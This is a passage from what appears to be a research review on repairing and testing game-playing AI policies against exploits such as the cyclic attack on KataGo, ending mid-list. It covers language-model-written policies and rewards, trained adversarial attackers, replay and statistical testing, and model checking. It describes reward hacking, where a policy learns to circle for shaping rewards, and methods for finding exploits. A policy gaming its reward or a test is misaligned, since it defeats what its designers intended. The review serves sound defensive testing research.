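| Pong | 21 (43 minutes) | 20 (10 hours) | 19 (2.4 hours) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1.5 hours) | 302 (27 hours) | 443 (3.1 hours) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 minutes) | 1,383 (27 hours) | 939 (5.7 hours) | 1,669 |

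The comparison of times somewhat favours the programs. Each program received the position and speed of every object, which DQN and PPO normally have to work out from the screen. The researchers also suggested a strategy for Breakout, and they note that a heavily optimised reinforcement-learning setup can score about 450 on that game in 33 minutes.

When the model got feedback only from the short recordings, without the long games, its best Pong program scored 7 instead of 21. A short recording can mislead because it leaves out situations that occur later in the game. In Breakout, the upper rows of bricks send the ball back faster, so a program revised on the early part of the game is not written for the faster ball. Self-play also leaves out situations.

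A developer can read such a program and check it. In one revision, the model inferred from the ball's bounces that the right wall was at position 152, which anyone can check against the game. But none of these games has an opponent who studies the program for weaknesses.

### Do models know why they lost?

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, in which eight language models wrote programs to compete in six games, including poker and BattleSnake, where snakes try to outlive each other on a grid. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, two models could each take up to 30 actions to study the records of earlier games and edit their programs, which then played each other. The experiment covered 25,200 rounds.

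The records were detailed enough to show what had led to a loss, but most models made little use of them. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 assess the edits and compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones. In more than 65% of rounds, each model outside the Claude Sonnet family made its edits without having looked at anything that could justify them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall winner, gave an unsupported explanation for a loss in about 17% of rounds, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds. Models often named a cause after reading the first few lines of one record, although the deciding moment came later in the game. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, compared with about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

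Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Some of that drop would appear even if the model diagnosed its losses well, because it loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same opponent again. Stronger evidence of poor diagnosis comes from letting three models read their opponent's program from the previous round. Sonnet 4.5 opened the program in 99% of rounds and won slightly less often than before, while GPT-5 opened it in 13% and won more often. Reading the program evidently did not lead Sonnet 4.5 to a weakness it could use.

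All eight models date from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A weaker model can also learn better habits from a stronger one. In *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, Zhang (2026) took recordings of Sonnet 4.5 playing BattleSnake and had Sonnet rewrite the reasoning that preceded each command as an observation, a conclusion and an action. A small open model trained on up to 430 of these recordings beat its untrained version nine rounds to three, with one tie, but lost all 15 rounds to Sonnet 4.5.

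Zhang also tried giving more weight to recordings in which the model had checked its code before submitting it. Checking that a program runs does not show why it lost, and the change mainly reduced the number of broken programs. The trained model lost to the untrained one by six rounds to three. Both results exclude rounds that a broken program decided.

Records of play do help when the task is simple enough. In *Fly, Fail, Fix* (Zook, Spjut and Tremblay, 2025), GPT-4.1 had to adjust settings of *Flappy Bird*, such as the speed and spacing of the pipes, until a trained player scored 10, without changing the player. The player's score stayed at zero when GPT-4.1 saw only the settings, but settled around 10 when it also saw scores or pictures from five games per revision. A game's designer can make this kind of repair, but the owner of a Go program cannot, because the rules of Go are fixed.

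### Code written to beat known opponents

A language model can also write the attacker. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts policy-space response oracles, a method that usually trains each new policy by reinforcement learning against a mixture of the existing ones. In the adapted method, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the opponents' code or a summary of it, then writes the new policy as a program.

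The researchers tried this on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc poker. In the simplest version, the model wrote each program in one reply. In another, it could revise a losing program up to ten times. The most elaborate version used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model produces many variants of a program and keeps working on those that score best. The table gives each method's average loss per match against whichever test opponent beat it most heavily:

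| How the policies came about | Rock-paper-scissors | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 66.7 | 19.6 |
| Up to ten revisions | 31.6 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 25.2 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 423.2 | 58.4 |

Hennes and colleagues call this figure exploitability within a population, which is a weaker measure than true exploitability. The test opponents were 43 hand-written programs in rock-paper-scissors and only three strategies in poker, one of them close to perfect. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished policies. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move, and an opponent who knew how it predicts could probably exploit it. Random play can't be exploited this way, but it would win nothing from weak opponents.

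The model's results depended heavily on what it was shown about its opponents. Without information about them, its policies lost 614 points per match to the worst opponent. Showing it only the opponents in the current mixture also had a drawback, because the mixture often consisted almost entirely of the newest policy. Hennes and colleagues suspect that the model then wrote a program that beat that policy and few others. Showing it the top five opponents usually worked better.

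It is unclear whether the method works in games as large as StarCraft, where a description of the situation and the opponents may not fit in a prompt.

### Rewards that a policy can exploit

A language model can write the reward function used to train a policy, rather than the policy itself. Eureka (2023), an influential early system, generates hundreds of candidate reward functions, trains a policy with each in a fast simulator, and refines the most successful functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead try to identify why a reward function failed and ask the language model to correct the function.

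Their main tests use small grid worlds. In one called DoorKey, the player must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without extra rewards, a learner seldom reaches the goal by chance, so it has little to learn from. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward that added 0.02 for every step forward, a plausible way to encourage exploration, but the policy learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

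An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, each forward step gives 0.02, and the route to the goal takes 20 forward steps. A player who reaches the goal earns 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4, while one who circles for 200 forward steps until time runs out earns 200 × 0.02 = 4. Training to maximize this reward therefore favors circling.

Potential-based shaping is a standard way to avoid this. The designer gives each situation s a value Φ(s), for example 0 at the start, 0.3 with the key in hand and 0.6 with the door open. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

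γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor, usually just below 1, by which training discounts each later step. Over a game of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is γᵀ · Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every ending has the value 0, all policies receive the same total from the same start, so the extra reward cannot change which one is best. Picking up the key earns a bonus, and dropping it gives the bonus back. The rewards that the model wrote in this study do not have this form or its guarantee.

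After a short trial run, Wang, Tang and colleagues send the model its code, the results and a warning if the policy seems to earn plenty of reward without succeeding. The model can revise the reward up to three times:

| Task | No extra reward | Model's first reward | After revisions | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
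| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The diagnosis may not account for most of the large gains in the first two rows. The revision prompt also included a list of common mistakes, which the first prompt lacked. In KeyCorridor, revising with the list but no specific warnings produced 70.7% success, and revising with neither produced 11.5%. When the first attempt had the same guidance, revision brought no statistically clear improvement in any of six comparisons, which covered three models on two tasks. In LavaGap, the learner did best with no extra reward.

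The warnings could also do harm. In a small test on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the warning about reward without success. The warning had probably led the model to change rewards that were working.

A plausible reward can also fail to help in a competitive game, as happened when Luan and colleagues added a reward for individual moves in their Connect Four experiment. An opponent can make the problem worse by offering the rewarded event as bait. For example, a Go program that earned a bonus for every stone it captured might learn to chase small groups, and an opponent could then sacrifice a few stones at a time while taking the rest of the board. A repair that added such a bonus would replace one exploit with another.

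### Examples that teach a correction

The model can also produce the experience from which the policy learns. Teng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Teacher*, do this for π₀, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their coding agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, works in simulation:

1. It compares failed attempts with successful ones, if there are any, and looks for the moment where each failure began. A dropped pot may go back to a bad grip much earlier.
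2. It groups failures that seem to need the same correction.
3. For each group, it writes a program that takes over at that moment and finishes the task. It also has to predict what the change will do and name an observation that would prove it wrong.
4. It tests the program on one failure, then on two more, then on the rest of the group. A failed test stops the sequence and sends the agent back to revise the program.
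5. The robot policy trains on the successful corrections together with its own successes, and afterwards works without the agent.

If two similar proposals in a row solve nothing new, the agent has to reconsider its explanation instead of adjusting the same numbers again. Many of the models in *CodeClash* did not reliably reconsider their explanations when their changes failed.

On two sets of ten tasks, π₀'s success rate rose from 79.4% to 87.8% and from 80.4% to 90.6%. Training only on the policy's own successes gave 81.4% and 85.2%. On three kitchen tasks where π₀ had never succeeded, the method reached a 30% success rate. It reduced some types of failure more than others. When the robot placed two moka pots on a stove, misaligned grips on the handle fell from 22% of attempts to zero, but obstructions on the way to the second pot fell only from 10% to 8%.

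Recordings of successful corrections did not always make good training data. In one experiment, a policy trained on the unprocessed recordings never succeeded. The programs moved so smoothly and repetitively that the recordings probably had no examples of how to recover from the policy's own small errors. Teng and colleagues therefore ran the programs again with disturbances that partly carried over from one step to the next, making the arm drift off course. This raised success to 81%. Removing frames in which nothing moved raised it to 89%, and then discarding recordings that poorly matched the original policy's usual behavior raised it to 95%.

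These tests used new starting conditions but the same tasks the failures came from, so they show little about how the repair affected the robot's other skills.

### Repairing one game and measuring fourteen

*Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) measured a repair's wider effects in a small language model that plays 14 dialogue games. Training on successful games of all kinds had already raised the model's overall score from 13 to 44, but it still scored zero in Wordle, where a player guesses a hidden five-letter word. The model repeated rejected guesses, gave words of the wrong length and ignored the feedback it had just received.

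Li built pairs of replies to the same point in a Wordle game. One was a reply from a successful game, and the other was the same reply with a single error added. Fixed rules produced these errors, so the main repair did not depend on a second language model. Training then minimised

−log σ( β · [ log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂) ] )

Here p₁ is the trained model's probability for the good reply and q₁ is the original model's, while p₂ and q₂ are the same probabilities for the bad reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training reacts to the difference.

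The formula depends only on the gap between the two replies. If the bad reply falls from 10% to 1% while the good one stays at 1%, the loss improves, although the model is no more likely to answer well. The other nine percentage points have gone to replies that the pair does not mention, and some of those may be new mistakes. This could explain what happened next. After training against repeated and wrong-length guesses, the model stopped repeating itself but began to invent words and give its answer twice. Li trained against those errors too, then used pairs drawn from the model's own games:

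| Stage | Score on all 14 games | Wordle games completed without a rule violation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on successful games | 43.9 | 2 of 3 |
| Against repeated and wrong-length guesses | 46.8 | 0 of 3 |
| Against invented words and double answers | 45.5 | 2 of 3 |
| Pairs from the model's own games | 48.5 | 3 of 3 |
| All changes to the weights scaled to 85% | 50.4 | 0 of 3 |

The model scored zero in every Wordle game it completed. It had learned to follow the rules without learning to find the word.

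The last stage was meant to restore general abilities that the earlier training had weakened. The overall score rose, but the stage also brought back a wrong-length guess, one of the first errors Li had repaired. Three Wordle games are a very small sample, and differences of a few points in the overall score could be noise. When Li repeated the stages under controlled conditions, only the first Wordle repair again raised the score, and the pairs from the model's own games lowered it by two points.

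An average over other abilities can also hide damage. In the final official test, the model averaged 44.1 on five general benchmarks, compared with 44.2 for the original. But its score for following instructions had fallen from 68.5 to 51.9, and a rise from 0 to 30.5 on a reasoning benchmark had offset the drop.

Li also tried corrections from a stronger model, but a set of 411 pairs, most with replies by GPT-5.5, lowered the finished model's score from 50.4 to 46.4. Correct replies can evidently be poor training data at that stage, though one experiment does not show that a stronger model's corrections are harmful in general.

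### A hypothetical repair of the cyclic attack

Suppose a developer gives a language model ten games that KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, a description of how the attack works, and the means to run and retrain KataGo.

The model could repair it with code by writing a program that runs beside the network and looks for rings. A program can easily count a ring's liberties correctly by marking each point it has already counted. When a ring ran short of liberties, the program could make the search examine moves that save it. A false alarm would waste time but wouldn't force a bad move.

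But the search would still rely on KataGo's faulty estimates unless the program could follow the fight to its end, including every eye and ko. The program might also define a ring too narrowly. One of the later attackers used a ring with bamboo joints, whose two halves do not touch, and a program that looked only for directly connected stones would miss it.

Changing the reward seems the least promising option, because KataGo is already penalized for losing the ring when it loses the game. The language model might propose an extra penalty for losing a large ring, but large rings are so rare in self-play that the penalty would seldom apply. A penalty large enough to affect play despite this could teach KataGo to avoid all rings, with the same drawbacks as a rule against forming them. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to avoid good rings, but it would not create the large-ring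 positions missing from self-play.

Training data would suit this fault better. The language model could write a program that generates ring positions and varies the features that Wu listed, such as the eyes, the liberties and the state of the group inside. It could borrow the testing sequence from *Agentic-Teacher*, trying a correction in one lost game, then in two more, then in the rest. KataGo would then train on games that start from the generated positions, much as it already does with handwritten ones.

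The model could still make a mistake in the first step by attributing the loss to a move near the capture, because KataGo's own estimate of the position often collapses only then. It could also generate thousands of positions that look different but need the same answer. A correction that wins against the recorded attacker's replies may fail against better ones, so the model would need to test corrections against an attacker that keeps adapting.

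## Testing a repair with old games, new variants and new attackers

After repairing a program, a developer has to check that the exploit no longer works, that ordinary play has not suffered, and that no easier exploit has taken its place. No single test covers all of this. It makes sense to start with the cheapest one, since a repair that fails it does not need the others:

| Test | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
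|---|---|---|
| Replay the lost games | The program avoids the recorded mistakes | The same mistake in any other position |
| Try variants, such as rotated or shifted positions and other openings | The correction carries over to situations the developer thought of | Situations nobody thought of |
| Rerun ordinary matches | Average strength has hardly changed | Rare regressions, and weaknesses that ordinary opponents never test |
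| Train fresh attackers on a stated budget | These attackers found nothing with that budget | Exploits that need a better attacker or more training |
| Invite the players back | These players found nothing in the time they had | Tactics that do not occur to people |

### Replays and variants

Replaying a lost game is difficult because the opponent's recorded moves no longer make sense once the repaired program plays a new move. A developer can instead set up the last position from which the program could have won, check which move it now chooses, and let the old attacker play on from there. The number of passed replays can also be misleading. For example, the 20 corrections that Luan and colleagues certified in Connect Four all concerned one board.

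Some variants take almost no work to make. Rotating and reflecting a Go position gives eight versions of it, and the correct move moves with the stones, so no expert has to work it out again. Shifting a ring of stones from the corner to the side is a harder test, but the edge of the board affects the fight, so somebody has to check the correct move again. KataGo's network of May 2023 would have failed this test, since a new attacker beat it with a ring at the side.

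A developer can also reach the trap from a different opening or change how many liberties each group has. Some variants should stay out of the training data. If the program has trained on all of them, the test shows only that it remembers the answers.

### Patches that fit only their tests

In automated program repair, a patch overfits if it passes its tests but fails on other inputs. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and its only tests are the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 7). A patch that always returns the second number passes both tests but is wrong for half of all pairs.

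He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, provide figures for a similar effect in trained policies. They tested agents on five simulated control tasks, including a two-legged robot, Walker2D, and a one-legged one, Hopper. A search tool spent two hours on each agent, looking for starting situations from which it failed. He and colleagues then retrained the agents on examples of better play, replayed the old failures, and ran a new two-hour search against the retrained agents:

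| Task | Failures found before the repair | Old failures that remained | Failures found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

The repair helped in every task, but replaying the old failures made it look much better than it was. In Walker2D, the average reduction over five runs was 98% when measured by replay and 58% when measured by the new search.

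Besides overfitting, the way the situations were chosen could also explain this gap. The first search picked them because the original agent failed in them, so almost any change to the agent would remove some of the failures. If two agents each fail in 1% of starting situations, but in mostly different ones, each will pass nearly all the situations in which the other fails, although neither is better. A new search with the same time limit avoids this bias.

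### How many games are enough

Suppose an exploit works in a fraction p of games, and the games are independent. The chance that the program gets through n games without a loss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1%, it would survive 100 games 37% of the time, so 100 clean games prove little. To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer needs

0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so n = log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If the repaired program plays 299 games without a loss, the developer can be 95% confident that the exploit works in under 1% of games. If the program loses one game, the developer needs 473 games in total to support the same claim. After n games without a loss, the loss rate is below roughly 3/n at the same confidence level. For instance, the gift attacker lost 200 straight games to KataGo's May 2024 network, which puts its success rate below about 1.5%.

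The calculation fails if the games are not independent. A deterministic policy always makes the same move in the same situation. If its opponent is also deterministic, every game from the same start is identical, and 299 games provide no more information than one. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) note in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that, with randomness switched off, each starting situation in their tests always plays out the same way.

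Partly random games fall somewhere in between. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent games as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of games played from each opening and ρ measures how closely the results from one opening resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). Suppose a developer plays 300 games, ten from each of 30 openings, and ρ is 0.5. Those games are worth about 55 independent ones, and a clean record then shows only that the loss rate is below about 5%. More openings help more than extra games from the same openings.

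Even when the games are independent, p applies only to one attacker against one program. The pass attacker's 1,000 straight losses to the patched KataGo put its success rate below 0.3%, yet the next attacker won every game against the same program playing without search. Results against an old attacker, however many, don't limit a new attacker's success rate, because the new one is trained specifically to find games that the program loses, not to sample at random from the same set of games.

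Measuring a loss of strength in ordinary matches takes more games, because the loss is usually small. The patched KataGo, for example, won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.456 · 0.544 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points, so its true win rate probably lies between 42.5% and 48.7%. That is a loss of 9 to 53 Elo points. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 9,600 games.

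*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against fixed opponents can favour programs that exploit those opponents' quirks but are themselves easy to exploit.

### Comparing both versions on the same cases

A repair can fix some situations and break others without changing the average. Running the old and new versions of the policy on the same situations shows both kinds of change.

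Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, did this with a simulated robot that often misunderstood reworded instructions. When told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", for example, it picked up a plate, although it knew how to turn on a stove. GPT-6 Astra edited 65 rows of the table that converts words into numbers for the robot's network, and moved the entries for words such as "cooker" towards those for familiar words such as "stove". Zhang and colleagues then tested both versions on 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen:

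| | Edited version succeeds | Edited version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original succeeds | 656 | 4 |
| Original fails | 48 | 57 |

The success rate rose from 86.3% to 92.0%, with 48 repairs and four regressions. To check whether this could be chance, Zhang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the 713 instructions on which both versions had the same result. If the edit made no real difference, each of the other 52 would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 48 to 4, in either direction, is

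2 · [C(52,0) + C(52,1) + C(52,2) + C(52,3) + C(52,4)] / 2⁵² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(52,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 52 cases. Comparing the two success rates as if they came from unrelated sets of instructions would give about 0.0003. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard instructions.

Even with no regressions, the test needs at least six repairs to give a probability below the usual threshold of 0.05. An earlier check of the same edit on 200 instructions had six repairs and two regressions, which gives a probability of 0.29. Zhang and colleagues then ran the larger test on every instruction in the held-out set without changing the edit, which reduces the concern that they kept testing until they got a good result.

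McNemar's test also doesn't measure whether the regressions are acceptable. Four failures in 765 may not matter much for a robot in a kitchen, but in a game, an opponent who discovered one of them could use it every time.

All 52 changes occurred among the 335 instructions that contained an edited word. The other 430 had the same results as before because the network looks up a row of the table only when the corresponding word appears. Without an edited word, it receives the same numbers and computes the same action. A developer can therefore focus on instructions that use the edited words when looking for regressions. KataGo, however, has no known set of weights that it uses only for rings of stones, so a repair to its weights could cause regressions anywhere.

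Some results change for reasons other than the edit. In a separate sample of 360 episodes, none of which used an edited word, two of Astra's three independent edits each appeared to repair the same episode. Zhang and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in how the simulator drew the scene were responsible. Running the unedited version twice would show how often results change without an edit.

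Random variation can also affect a whole test, and the main test used only one random seed. During practice, one edit produced 14 repairs and no regressions with one seed, but 2 repairs and 4 regressions with another.

Astra also ran 13 searches for repairs to other faults in this robot and a second one, such as trouble with unusual camera angles and with recovering from mistakes. It kept no edit in 12 of them. In the other, it kept an edit that raised successes from 336 to 341 out of 700, fixing 24 failures but causing 19 new ones, which is not a clear improvement.

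One discarded edit shows why a repair needs testing on final results. When the robot closed its gripper on nothing, the edit raised the chance that it would reopen the gripper from 5% to 15%, but successes fell from 213 to 208 out of 352. Some decisions to discard an edit may have been wrong. Two discarded edits later did better than the original on held-out tests. One raised successes from 334 to 359 out of 700, which is unlikely to be chance. The other raised them from 868 to 890 out of 1,484, which is only just significant at the 0.05 level.

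The instructions in this study came from a fixed benchmark, and nobody chose new wording to defeat the edit. Developers can therefore learn a lot from the study about variants and regressions, but nothing about opponents.

### Finding failures without a known right answer

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and looks for differences, so nobody has to know the correct answer. DELTA, a tool by He and colleagues, uses it to find situations in which an agent could have done better. It first records the agent during a search for serious failures, then trains a second agent, the challenger, on those recordings alone. It then runs both agents from the same starting situations and flags each situation from which the challenger earns more reward. The examples of better play in the repair described above came from these runs.

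DELTA flagged an average of 2,518 situations per task, but many of them probably reflect the same few faults. In MountainCar, it flagged 3,752 situations in 58 small regions of the possible starting positions and speeds. When He and colleagues grouped the agent's runs by similarity, they found only three or four patterns of behaviour. DELTA also counted any difference in reward, even one from reaching the goal flag a single step sooner.

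The original program can serve as the challenger to the repaired version. A position from which the original wins and the repaired version loses is a possible regression. But comparing programs cannot reveal a mistake they share. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge rings of stones, so a comparison among them could easily have missed the problem.

Failure-based testing uses what people know about where failures are likely. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start with the situations that should be hardest, such as a cart that is already moving fast when the agent has to balance a pole on it. Their method then places new tests in the largest gaps that earlier tests have left. They tried it on well-trained agents that seldom fail:

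| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random tests until the first failure | Failure-based tests until the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 |

The last two columns are averages over 20 repetitions. The Cart Pole agent would pass all 299 random tests about half the time, and the Mountain Car agent about 85% of the time. Passing is the correct result, because both agents fail in well under 1% of situations. But an opponent who can choose the situation can pick one where the agent fails, however rare it is.

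The method depends on a good guess about which situations are hard. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected the most failures from a car at rest at the bottom of the valley, but the failures lay a little to the right. Another method, which looks for situations with low rewards, needed only 96 tests in Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, every success earns the same reward, so rewards could not guide that method's search. It needed 2,341 tests, almost five times as many as random testing.

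Go players have already made good guesses about where a repaired KataGo might fail. A developer could start by testing very large rings, rings with few liberties and rings that contain other rings, then test a range of intermediate combinations of size, liberties and nesting.

### Training fresh attackers

A trained attacker searches for failures without anyone having to guess where they are. Its results set a minimum on how exploitable the program is. If v* is the value of the game and v(π, a) is the program's average score against attacker a, then for every attacker

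exploitability of π ≥ v* − v(π, a)

because the best response does at least as well as any attacker that somebody has trained. An attacker that never wins therefore proves nothing, since the inequality then says only that exploitability is at least zero or some negative number.

A failed attack can be misleading, as Timbers and colleagues found when they trained attackers against their own AlphaZero chess program. The attacker learned to beat an early version, saved after 50,000 training steps, but not any version with 100,000 steps or more. The later versions were still far from perfect, since even with search the program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish at any setting above level 5. They think the attacker never found a way to win and so had no successes to learn from. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment, so several failures of the same method are not much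 better evidence than one.

Starting from a network that can already play the game might avoid this problem. Practising first against weaker versions of the program, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did in Go, also avoids it.

Different kinds of attackers also miss different things. In a simplified form of poker, Timbers and colleagues compared their trained attacker with an older method, which looks only a short way ahead and assumes that the opponent will keep calling. The table gives the share of the true exploitability that each one found:

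| Fixed opponent | Trained attacker | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The older method is ideal against a player who always calls, because its assumption is exactly right. A developer should therefore use several methods and report the best result, which is still a valid minimum. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this with three attackers, each built by a different method.

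It also helps to test the attacker on policies with known weaknesses. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, trained attackers for an auction game small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. The test policies mixed a nearly perfect strategy with random play. The attacker's estimates were 0.903 for a true exploitability of 0.900 and 0.039 for 0.043, but only 0.011 for 0.020. A result of zero therefore shows only that exploitability is below about 0.04. In a more complicated version of the game, this limit rose to about 0.10.

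Nobody can calculate exact exploitability in Go, but a developer can check an attack method by also running it on the unrepaired program. If the method does not find the known exploit there with the planned amount of compute, its failure against the repaired program is very little evidence that the repair worked. The original cyclic attack took about 2,223 GPU-days to find, so an attacker trained from scratch for 100 GPU-days would probably fail against either version.

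Besides compute, a statement of the budget should include where the attacker started, how many attackers the developer trained, how much search the program used, and what the attacker could see. Tseng and colleagues' attackers, for example, could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The developer should also set the budget in advance. Wang and colleagues nearly cancelled their attack a few days before it succeeded, and a developer who hopes the repair has worked has even more reason to stop early.

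The attacker's compute budget in a test should depend on how much compute a real opponent could obtain. In Go, Tseng and colleagues raised one attacker's win rate against a repaired KataGo from 0% to 92% using 8% as much compute as the defence had used. A developer who gave the attacker only 1% might have missed this weakness.

### Inviting the players back

Human players can test a repair in ways that a trained attacker may not, because they know what the exploit was meant to achieve and can adapt it. They should play a version that does not change during the test, so that anything they discover can be repeated. They also need time; Kellin Pelrine, for example, failed more than 20 times before one of the newer ring attacks worked for him.

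A policy's average result in public games is almost useless for finding exploits. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its public games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. Developers should look for players who keep winning and ask how they do it. When players share their discoveries, the test becomes harder for the policy, but their games become even less statistically independent.

It makes sense to invite human players after the new attackers have finished, so that the players can study the attackers' games. Pelrine learned the original cyclic attack this way.

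### Testing the tests

A repair can pass every test because the tests are too easy. Mutation testing checks for this by making faulty copies of a program, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, based their mutants on real mistakes by developers. They examined 2,787 online posts and derived 15 kinds of fault, such as training for too short a time or giving too little weight to later rewards, eight of which their tool uses. In experiments on four simulated tasks, including parking a car, the tool distinguished strong methods of generating tests from weak ones. It was also much more sensitive to test quality than an earlier tool, RLMutation.

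Training the same agent twice can produce different results, which makes it difficult to decide whether a test has detected a mutant. Suppose three normal agents score 100, 95 and 60 on a test, and three mutants score 80, 70 and 50. Comparing the third normal agent with the first mutant would make the mutant look better.

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RLMutation, therefore considers groups of agents as well as single pairs. One rule it discusses counts a mutant as detected only if the difference between the groups is both statistically significant and reasonably large. Tambon and colleagues found that the choice of rule can change whether a test counts as detecting a mutant. They also leave out mutants that all or none of the tests detect, because these don't help compare the tests.

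These mutants contain ordinary training mistakes, so a set of tests that catches them could still miss an exploit. KataGo's old networks are better suited to testing a repair of the cyclic attack, because researchers have beaten them in known ways. The June 2022 network, which had never trained on ring positions, should fail a good set of ring tests. The May 2023 network, which lost to a ring at the side of the board, and the May 2024 network, which lost to a large oblong ring, should fail it too. If the May 2023 network passes, the tests probably need more rings at the side.

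## Proving that a repair holds

Tests sample the games an opponent could play, but a proof can cover all of them. For very small games, software can calculate exactly how often a repaired policy will fail. For larger networks, software can compute new weights that are certain to correct a list of known mistakes. Neither method comes close to proving that KataGo is safe from ring attacks.

### Checking every situation a policy can reach

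Model checking starts from a complete description of a game, which lists the situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every result. The software begins with the opening situation, runs the policy to get its action, and adds every situation that could follow. It repeats this for each new situation until no more appear. Since the policy has fixed the action in each situation, only chance affects what happens next, and the software can calculate the probability that a stated property holds, such as "the car eventually reaches the flag".

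*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a model with four situations. At the start, action A leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and to a halfway point with probability 0.7. Action B leads to the halfway point with probability 0.4 and otherwise fails. From the halfway point, the only action reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails. A policy that chooses A therefore succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and one that chooses B with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A repair that switches the policy from B to A raises the probability of success by 0.54, with no margin of error.

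Gross's main example is a trained network that schedules maintenance for three bridges over 20 years. The full model has 156,579 situations, but the policy reaches at most 27,856 of them. A bridge fails with probability 3.5%, although a perfect policy would reduce this to zero. When Gross made the network treat every year as one of the last four, the figure rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the network had learned to neglect the bridges towards the end, since a collapse after year 20 would cost it nothing. (Gross made up some of the rates at which the bridges decay, so the percentages say little about real bridges.)

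The size of the network hardly matters, because the software only has to run it once in each situation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* extends this method to policies that choose their actions at random, again regardless of the number of layers or neurons. KataGo is hard to check this way because Go has so many positions.

### What an opponent changes

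In a two-player game, the simplest approach is to fix both players' policies. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) did this for a simplified Pokémon battle, in which two creatures fight until one runs out of health. A full battle, starting from 100 health points each, was too large to check within 24 hours. An endgame with 20 points and one healing potion took under seven minutes to check, because the two policies reached only 6,720 situations. With both players' choices left open, the same endgame had more than 31 million situations, and the computer ran out of memory.

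In an even smaller endgame, one player won with probability 34% and the other with 66%. These figures are exact but apply only to that pair of policies. A different opponent might beat the stronger player every time.

To cover every opponent, the software has to hold only the repaired policy fixed. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) uses the same idea from the attacker's side. It treats the fixed policy under attack as part of the environment, so the attacker faces a single-player problem. If that problem is small enough, a model checker can solve it exactly by calculating the highest probability of winning that any attacker could achieve. An attacker who achieves it is a best response, so the result also gives the policy's exploitability. But the model then has to include every move an attacker could make.

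The model can also be wrong. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, point out that an adversary who controls part of a system can violate the assumptions behind the model's probabilities. Their method searches for the violations that would do the most harm.

### Combining a language model with a checker

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, also by Gross, uses a model checker to guide a language model's edits. The procedure has three stages:

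1. The language model reads the description of the game and the requirement, then writes all the weights of a small network. It also lists 5 to 20 situations with the action it intends in each, and a script checks that the network chooses those actions.
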